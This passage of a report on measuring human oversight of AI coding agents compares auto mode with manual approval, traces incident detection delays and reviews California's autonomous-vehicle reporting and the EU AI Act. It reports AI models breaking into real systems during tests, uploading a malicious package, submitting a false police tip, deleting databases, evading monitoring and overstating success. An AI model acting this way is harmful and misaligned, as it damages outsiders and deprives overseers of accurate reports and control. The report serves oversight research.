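Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the pipeline flagged 1% of the manual sessions and 3% of the auto mode sessions. It would find harm in 63 manual sessions (6.3% of 1,000) and 72 auto mode sessions (2.4% of 3,000). Auto mode has the higher overall rate of harm found whenever the pipeline flags its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That is possible, since longer sessions give the pipeline more to flag. Anthropic published neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions.

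Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode was still optional at the time. The Gusto engineer, for example, turns it off for production infrastructure. If many people did the same, manual sessions would include more of the work in which an action of severity 7 is possible. A bias against auto mode is also likely, because its sessions probably contain more actions. If they do, a comparison per action would favour auto mode by more than the published figures do.

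Assigning the mode at random would remove the effect of users' choices. Comparing only sessions that touch production systems would be an easier improvement. Anthropic gives no figure for sessions that skip permissions, where the formula predicts the most harm.

### Security flaws in committed code

Some harm is delayed, as when a security flaw sits in finished code until an attacker finds it. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns known to be risky, on each project before and after every commit. They counted the findings that appeared and those that disappeared. The last column is the difference between the two counts.

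| Who wrote the committed code | Flaws introduced per 1,000 lines | Flaws fixed per 1,000 lines | Net increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| People and an agent | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| An agent, more than 99% | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Code written almost wholly by agents introduced nearly four times as many flaws per line as code written by people. When agents and people both contributed, the net increase was about the same as for people alone. This is consistent with human participation keeping flaws out, but the three groups differ in their projects and tasks, and the flaws counted are Semgrep findings, which are only suspected flaws.

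The overall rate raises another doubt, because at 0.13 flaws per 1,000 lines across all commits, it is barely above the 0.12 for people alone. If the overall rate pools every line, code written almost wholly by agents can have made up at most about 6% of the lines, even though it came from 41% of the sessions. The commits credited to people must then include some very large ones. If those contain imported libraries or generated files with few findings, the rate for code that people wrote by hand could be well above 0.12.

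The table compares who wrote the code, not how closely anyone reviewed it. The one hint about review is that developers kept 65% of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything and 56% when they shared the work. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher figure could mean better code or less scrutiny. The amount of code written almost entirely by the agent is probably growing, because sessions of this kind rose from under 20% of the total in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

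### Accident risk and loss of oversight

Accident risk is the chance that an agent does harm before anything stops it. Loss of oversight is a separate problem, where people can no longer notice, understand or stop what their agents do. A team can have fewer accidents and less oversight at the same time. With an automated reviewer, only about one of the hypothetical team's ten dangerous actions runs, but if the team has also stopped reading logs and finished work, it may not find out about that one.

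Detection delay is a practical sign of this loss:

detection delay = time when a person who could act learned of the action − time when the agent took it

A long delay matters most when damage accumulates, as it does after an agent exposes a password. Suppose each dangerous action causes one unit of harm per day until somebody notices. In the original week, 8.9 such actions run, and the harm is 8.9 units if developers notice each one within a day. With the reviewer, only 1.1 run, but the harm is 99 units if nobody notices for 90 days. The reviewer's advantage disappears once the delay is about eight times as long. The delay matters less for a deleted database, because most of the harm happens at once.

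The average delay between an incident and its discovery can mislead because it omits incidents that nobody has found. A thorough search of old logs can raise the average by turning up cases from months ago, even though the organisation has become better at noticing them. Grouping incidents by when they happened is therefore more useful than grouping them by when they were found, although the latest group will always look quick because its slower discoveries are still to come.

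### How long Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed

The dates in Anthropic's incident reports from 2026 show how long an action can go unnoticed at a company that records what its agents do. The incidents arose in tests and internal use, and the cybersecurity tests deliberately ran without the safeguards of released products, so the reports can't show how often customers' agents do harm.

| Incident | When it happened | Who learned of it, and when | Delay |
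|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | Anthropic, in August | Six to eight months |
| The earliest of three break-ins reported in July | April | Anthropic, on 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a police website | 18 July | Philadelphia police, on 7 October | 81 days |

The January date comes from Anthropic's September assessment, and the April date from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Most of the delay was in noticing the incidents. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and identified the three incidents the next. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed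 anything either. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone checking every few hours could have stepped in if they had recognised what they saw.

Anthropic took even longer to understand the incidents. On 30 July it described them as closer to operational failures, in which Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. Six weeks later, after re-running parts of the sessions with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had read the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It added that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

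Even a short delay in stopping a harmful action can allow damage. In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. PyPI's automated security removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

The police tip combined a long delay with little harm. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Claude was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Claude filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* dates that notice to 7 October. The 81 days are therefore how long the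 police went without knowing, and Anthropic must have found out somewhat earlier.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases with minimal impact, such as Claude working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. An incident count that weighted these the same as the break-ins would be a poor measure of harm. How long they went unnoticed is still informative, because the next kind of action to go unnoticed might do more harm.

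The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found the remaining case when it tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The model's task was to break into a simulated network, so the 21% rate isn't an estimate for ordinary work.

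### Why noticing now depends on other models

After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. Reading those 9.2 million at one minute each would have taken a person working 2,000 hours a year about 77 years. The search found no further cases of similar severity.

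Automated monitoring can shorten detection delay from months to seconds, but people then depend on the monitor to notice problems. Anthropic replayed the three main incidents through several of its monitors. New monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably, and auto mode's reviewer would have blocked two of the three incidents. Other new monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI attack because that reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated. Auto mode's designers had anticipated this weakness and withheld the agent's explanations from the reviewer.

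In these incidents the agents left complete records, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence. Detection could take longer if an agent tried to hide it. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis of their SWE-chat data by the research group Transluce, which found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of sessions and exaggerated claims of success in 1.8%. An exaggerated claim delays detection because the person believes the work is finished and stops looking.

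### Accidents and near-accidents in deployed products

In ordinary use, people often notice an accident quickly because something of theirs has disappeared. They also need to know the permission setting to learn anything about oversight from the accident. If a person approved the destructive command, human review failed. If a reviewer model allowed it, the model's review failed. If nothing checked it, oversight didn't cover that command.

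The setting is known in three near-accidents with Claude Code inside Anthropic, where auto mode was on. Anthropic reports that the reviewer stopped each of these actions:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on a computing cluster). It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors.
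- A user asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

Anthropic picked these cases to illustrate auto mode's success, so they can't be used to judge what it misses. In them, severe actions arose during routine work while the human oversight ratio was low, and no damage resulted.

Reported accidents show how little time a person may have to intervene. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that an agent in Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds, though the article wrongly describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged deletion by Claude Code. At an even pace of about 466 files per second, a developer who pressed Esc after 20 seconds would already have lost more than 9,000 files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000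 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another, so a command aimed at one folder can delete files somewhere else. A permission prompt showing only the command might not have revealed this.

In the third accident, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and wiped it. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"), reports that backups recovered only part of the data, and draws a lesson about the harm unrestricted rights can do. An agent with unrestricted rights can still stop and ask before it acts, so having those rights doesn't mean it was running in a permission-skipping mode. Without a record of the permission setting, none of these three accidents is evidence for or against human approval.

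Public cases are also a poor guide to how often agents fail. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that incident databases mostly capture dramatic public failures, such as an agent that deleted the emails of Meta's alignment director while she watched. The subtler failures that companies discover internally rarely appear. Reported accidents may therefore rise because there are more agents or because the press is more interested, and dividing by the number of actions would correct for the growth in use but not for the press interest.

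### What the decline in human checks means

Anthropic argues that supervision is changing form. Its main evidence is that experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted more turns. In its view, people need to be able to intervene when it matters. It therefore advises governments against requiring human approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The flagged-session comparison and the low catch rate at permission prompts both fit this argument.

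Interrupting an agent works only when there is time. A developer who is watching can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but not one that erases a database in nine seconds. Fast, irreversible actions have to be checked before they run, and in auto mode another model does the checking. So the case for fewer approvals now depends at least as much on the automated reviewer as on watchful users.

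The February evidence also comes from people who had chosen to give up approvals. Since August, many new users have had auto mode from the start, and they may not be in the habit of watching the agent. If Anthropic's account holds for them too, they should interrupt more often than the 5% of turns it measured for newcomers under manual approval. Anthropic also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, so the shift from approving to monitoring may be slower or take another form.

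Under the heading "Autonomy is outpacing oversight", Baumann and colleagues report that agents wrote nearly all the committed code in 41% of sessions. Agents asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted or pushed back in about half. They conclude that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to seek guidance, which leaves users to step in when agents don't ask.

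This complaint is more about agents failing to ask than about people failing to look. Pushback from users in SWE-chat stayed fairly stable even as the share of sessions in which agents wrote almost all the code more than doubled. Anthropic and Baumann and colleagues therefore agree that people still steer actively. They disagree about how much agents help by stopping themselves, and their results don't settle the question because they define clarification requests differently. Neither data set shows whether people object to the right things.

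Mitchell and colleagues make the most pessimistic argument, that using agents wears down the domain knowledge, vigilance and critical thinking that oversight needs. They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for its rare failures. If they are right, a team's catch rate will decline over the years even if its prompts and settings stay the same.

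Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the decline could reinforce itself. A tired overseer approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the agent's developer records the approval as a success. Training on these records then favours plans that are easy to skim, which further weakens the next overseer's scrutiny. This follows, without anyone intending it, whenever approval is used in place of careful review in the training data. They present it as a potential risk and report no measured case.

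They answer three objections:

- People may adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise a chain of actions as it unfolds.
- Better explanations and logs may solve the problem. They agree that these help, but point out that people need the same weakening skills to use them, and that explanations can create unearned trust.
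- Better-aligned models may need less oversight. They reply that such models don't exist yet, and that training on users' preferences can reward the agreeable, confident style that discourages scrutiny.

The reply about alignment works better against the claim that oversight will become unnecessary than against the claim that a falling ratio can be safe. If a model proposes fewer dangerous actions, *p* falls, and people can review less without more harm. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer rate is a large improvement, but it is still far too high for anyone to stop checking such work.

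The evidence for lost skill is only suggestive, because much of it comes from other kinds of automation, from essay writing with chatbots, and from people's accounts of their own attention. A direct test would give the same developers planted faults at intervals over a year or more and compare heavy users of agents with light ones. There is some evidence that lost vigilance can return, since participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more silent defects after seeing their first-round results.

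The risk also depends on where oversight declines. People refused so few dangerous commands in Anthropic's test that a further decline at permission prompts would remove little protection. A decline during planning or the review of finished work would remove much more, because developers still do most of their steering there and an automated reviewer of single actions doesn't replace them.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes oversight saturation, which can happen without any decline in anyone's skill. Activity grows with the number of agents, while a reviewer's capacity stays roughly fixed. If one person can properly examine 100 actions an hour and each agent produces 50 that need it, two agents use up that person's capacity. With six agents, either two thirds of those actions go without proper review or each gets a third of the attention it needs. The paper warns that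 this can go on unnoticed for a long time before any particular failure slips through, so a clean record is weak evidence that oversight is adequate.

They suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and having people review only those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to affect outsiders. This approach is similar to Anthropic's advice, and adopting it would mean lowering the unweighted ratio on purpose. Much like Mitchell and colleagues, they also recommend reserving some decisions for people even when a machine could make them, so that reviewers keep their skills.

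When several agents work together, it is harder to notice, understand and stop what happens. The reasons for a decision may be spread over several agents' logs. If a person shuts down an agent that has launched subagents, and the software does not pass the signal on, the subagents keep running with nobody in charge of them. An organisation can check for this by deliberately stopping a harmless run and measuring the time until the last tool call by any subagent.

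## Reporting an oversight indicator and setting thresholds

California has already tried publishing a ratio of human intervention to machine activity. For about a decade, companies testing self-driving cars there had to report how far the cars drove themselves and how often they "disengaged", meaning the software gave up control or a safety driver took over. Many people treated miles per disengagement as a score. In April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped the reports.

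### What went wrong with disengagement reports

A disengagement counted if the technology failed, or if safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) points out that the rules defined neither "immediate" nor "safe operation". According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), some manufacturers left out takeovers they considered unnecessary. Two companies whose drivers behaved identically could therefore publish different rates.

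The figures also depended on where the cars drove. Claims Journal (2020) reports that in 2019 Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise 12,221. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo also used easier suburban roads, so the similar figures don't show that the cars were equally good. Apple improved from about one mile per disengagement to 118 in a year, but it also drove far fewer miles. Tesla reported no disengagements, but on a single 12-mile trip.

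Companies also changed their opinions of the measure. In early 2019 Waymo publicised a 50% fall in its disengagement rate, but a year later it said the metric gave no relevant insight into what its cars could do.

A public score can also change behaviour. Chris Urmson, then head of the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that the score put pressure on test drivers deciding whether to engage the system. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California’s self-driving car reports*, said a company could look good by driving easy freeway miles in California and doing its real testing elsewhere.

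The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies now report more specific events, listed in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026):

- takeovers by a test driver after a defined system failure
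- driverless cars that stop in a traffic lane and need a person to move them
- hard braking by test vehicles, with a numerical definition
- total miles travelled

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this history to describe four ways monitoring data can fail to support a comparison, all of which apply to AI agents.

| Problem | Self-driving cars | AI agents |
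|---|---|---|
| The event is not the thing that matters | A takeover is not a crash | An approval is not a caught mistake |
| The opportunities differ | One fleet drives more miles | One agent takes more actions |
| The conditions differ | Freeways or city streets | Prototypes or production systems |
| The recording differs | Some companies omit takeovers | Some logs credit automatic approvals to a person |

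### A procedure for publishing or judging a figure

1. State the claim that the figure should support, such as "people check most severe actions before they run".
2. Fix the unit. For approvals this is one tool call, with separate subtotals for reads and for subagents' calls.
3. Split the decisions by who or what made them: a person, a written rule, an automated reviewer, or nothing.
4. Report each severity class separately. A weighted ratio can accompany the classes if its weights stay fixed.
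5. Give medians and tails, such as the 99th percentile, and the number of observations behind them.
6. Hold users' experience constant.
7. Mark every change of product default, model or logging on the chart, with its date.
8. Add a catch rate from planted actions, its confidence interval, and the share of harmless actions that people refused.

Step 6 requires a small calculation. The analyst works out the rate for each experience group, then combines the groups in the proportions they had in a chosen base month:

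adjusted rate = sum of (group's share of actions in the base month × group's rate now)

Suppose experienced users account for 75% of actions and have 5% prompt coverage, while new users account for the rest and have 25% coverage. Overall coverage is 10%. If new users' share of actions grows to half, overall coverage rises to 15%, although neither group's coverage has changed. The adjusted rate stays at 10%.

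No single measure covers every way in which oversight can fail, and each can move for a harmless reason.

| Measure | Calculation | What a change can warn of | Harmless cause of the same change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt coverage, by severity | Actions that paused for a person ÷ all actions in the class | Fall: severe actions run without a human decision | A sandbox now contains the action |
| Approval rate | Prompts accepted ÷ all prompts | Rise: people click through | The agent proposes fewer bad actions |
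| Auto-approval share, split by rule and model | Actions run without asking ÷ all actions | Rise: rules are too broad, or everything depends on one model | More of the work is routine |
| Permission-skipping share | Sessions in that mode ÷ all sessions | Rise: more actions have no reviewer | More work takes place in isolated test environments |
| Interruption rate | Turns a person stopped ÷ all turns | Fall: people have stopped watching | The agent makes fewer mistakes |
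| Clarification requests | Turns in which the agent asked ÷ all turns | Fall: the agent guesses | Users give clearer instructions |
| Unattended run length | Median and 99th percentile, in minutes and actions | Rise: more can go wrong before anyone looks | Tools are slow |
| Review time per action | Seconds approving, watching and reviewing ÷ actions | Fall: people have too little time to read | More actions need no review |
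| Catch rate | Planted actions refused ÷ planted actions shown | Fall: human approval protects less | The test became harder |
| Handoff rate, by type of case | Cases passed to a person ÷ all cases | Fall: customers can't reach a person | The agent solves more cases |
| Detection delay | Median and longest time from action to discovery | Rise: people are losing track | A new search found old incidents |

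### How an honest series can mislead

Suppose the invented team's software starts logging 10,000 harmless file reads that the agent has always made each week. The team still answers 1,000 prompts a week, but the log now contains 20,000 actions instead of 10,000. Prompt coverage therefore halves from 10% to 5%, even though every published number is correct and the team's supervision hasn't changed.

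Weighting does not fully solve this, because the team's weighted ratio still drops from 32% to 22% when each read has a weight of 1. Coverage of severe actions stays at 40 out of 80, which is one reason to publish the classes separately. Anyone judging the series should also ask for the numerator and denominator of each ratio, since a steady 1,000 prompts would show that only the denominator had changed. The team can repair the series by excluding the new reads or by publishing both versions for a few weeks.

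In California, for example, reported autonomous-vehicle test mileage fell from 9.1 million miles in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*. This is likely because Waymo moved cars from testing to commercial service, which the reports did not cover.

### How thresholds could work

Setting a threshold means deciding in advance how to respond when a measure reaches a certain level, changes at a certain rate, or records a single event of a specified kind. The numbers below are illustrations for the invented team.

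| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Prompt coverage of severe actions falls by a quarter within a month | Closer study: read a sample of sessions and find the cause |
| People refuse fewer than half of 50 planted severe actions | Tighter permissions: narrow the allow rules and add another reviewer until a new test goes well |
| One severe action runs with no check of any kind | Incident review, even if it caused no harm |

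Thresholds should trigger investigations rather than serve as targets. A team required to reach 20% prompt coverage could do so by asking people to approve file reads, which would tire them without making anything safer.

Chance also limits how tight a threshold can be. With 80 severe actions a week and a true review rate of 50%, the weekly figure can easily vary by 11 percentage points either way. The catch-rate trigger in the table performs better. If people normally refuse 60% of planted actions, it would give a false alarm in about 6% of tests, and it would detect a fall in the true rate to 40% in about 90% of tests. But after a switch to auto mode, the team sees only 20 prompts a week. At two added planted prompts a week, it would take about six months to collect 50 results.

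Choosing a level by its effect on harm takes much more data. An organisation would need the number of actions in each severity class, the harm that followed, and the oversight in place at the time, ideally assigned at random. Suppose one action in 100,000 causes serious harm. A study would need about 2.3 million actions under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that weaker oversight doubles this rate. At 10,000 actions a week, the invented team would take almost nine years to collect both sets. A large developer could collect that many actions quickly, but would still have to find out which ones caused harm. Until such data exist, a team can only set thresholds from its own normal variation and from how much risk it is willing to accept.

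No AI developer or public body appears to have adopted a threshold for human attention per agent action. The closest product feature is auto mode's return to manual prompts after repeated blocks, but it is triggered by the agent's behaviour, not by a lack of human attention.

California's new rules offer a model for both triggers and responses. Companies must report hard braking when a test vehicle on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Two companies can apply that definition and get the same answer. An equally precise trigger for an agent might be deleting more than 100 files outside its project.

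The DMV can also now restrict a company without suspending its permit. Under the 2018 rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did. According to the California State Assembly, it can now reduce a company's fleet size, operating area or hours, or require a person in the vehicle, and the company can ask it to lift the restriction by submitting data on how it fixed the problem. An organisation could similarly limit how many of its agents run at once, which systems they can access, or whether they may run overnight.

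### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight and record-keeping for high-risk systems but sets no rate of human review. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14*, *Article 12* and *Article 26* pages.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk, as the Act defines that term, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

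Article 14 sets a number only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This rule makes approval mandatory for one kind of decision, regardless of how many other decisions people review.

Article 12 requires automatic logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system's operation, and Article 26 requires organisations to keep them for at least six months. The log must name the people who verified a result only when the system is used for biometric identification. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough. It proposes that logs also record each point of human oversight, each transfer of authority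 and who owned the final decision. An organisation would need much of the same information to calculate an oversight ratio.

None of these duties applies yet. Under an amendment that the European Union adopted in July 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Most coding agents would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants normally would.

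The Act also provides for Commission guidelines on applying these articles, and those guidelines could give more detail on how to demonstrate effective oversight. A planted-action test would be more relevant evidence than a count of approvals, because the Act's standard is whether people can detect problems and resist over-reliance.

### Should the law require approval?

Anthropic advises against laws that require human approval of every action, because experienced users tend to move from approving individual actions to monitoring the agent. It would rather governments focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. It also argues that an agent's autonomy depends on the model, the user and the product together, so it wants developers to measure agents in real use as well as before release.

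The low catch rates at permission prompts support this objection. But Anthropic sells agents that are more useful when they stop less often, and its evidence comes mainly from software, which is unusually easy to test.

Irreversible actions are different because a person who intervenes afterwards is too late. They are also rare enough to check individually. At the 0.8% share that Anthropic estimated for its API, 80 of the invented team's 10,000 weekly actions would be irreversible, compared with its original 1,000 prompts. People took 33 seconds with each of the clearest prompts in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. At that pace, reviewing the 80 irreversible actions would take 44 minutes, while reviewing all 10,000 would take about 92 hours.

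Developers seem to want limits like these. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

A legal requirement would still face two difficulties. Irreversible actions are hard to define because they depend on the situation as well as the command, and people may approve one without noticing the danger. A rule for firm approval points would therefore work best if it covered a short list of consequences, such as payments above a set amount or the deletion of data without a backup. It should also require the prompt to show those consequences and the organisation to plant test actions to check whether its reviewers notice them.
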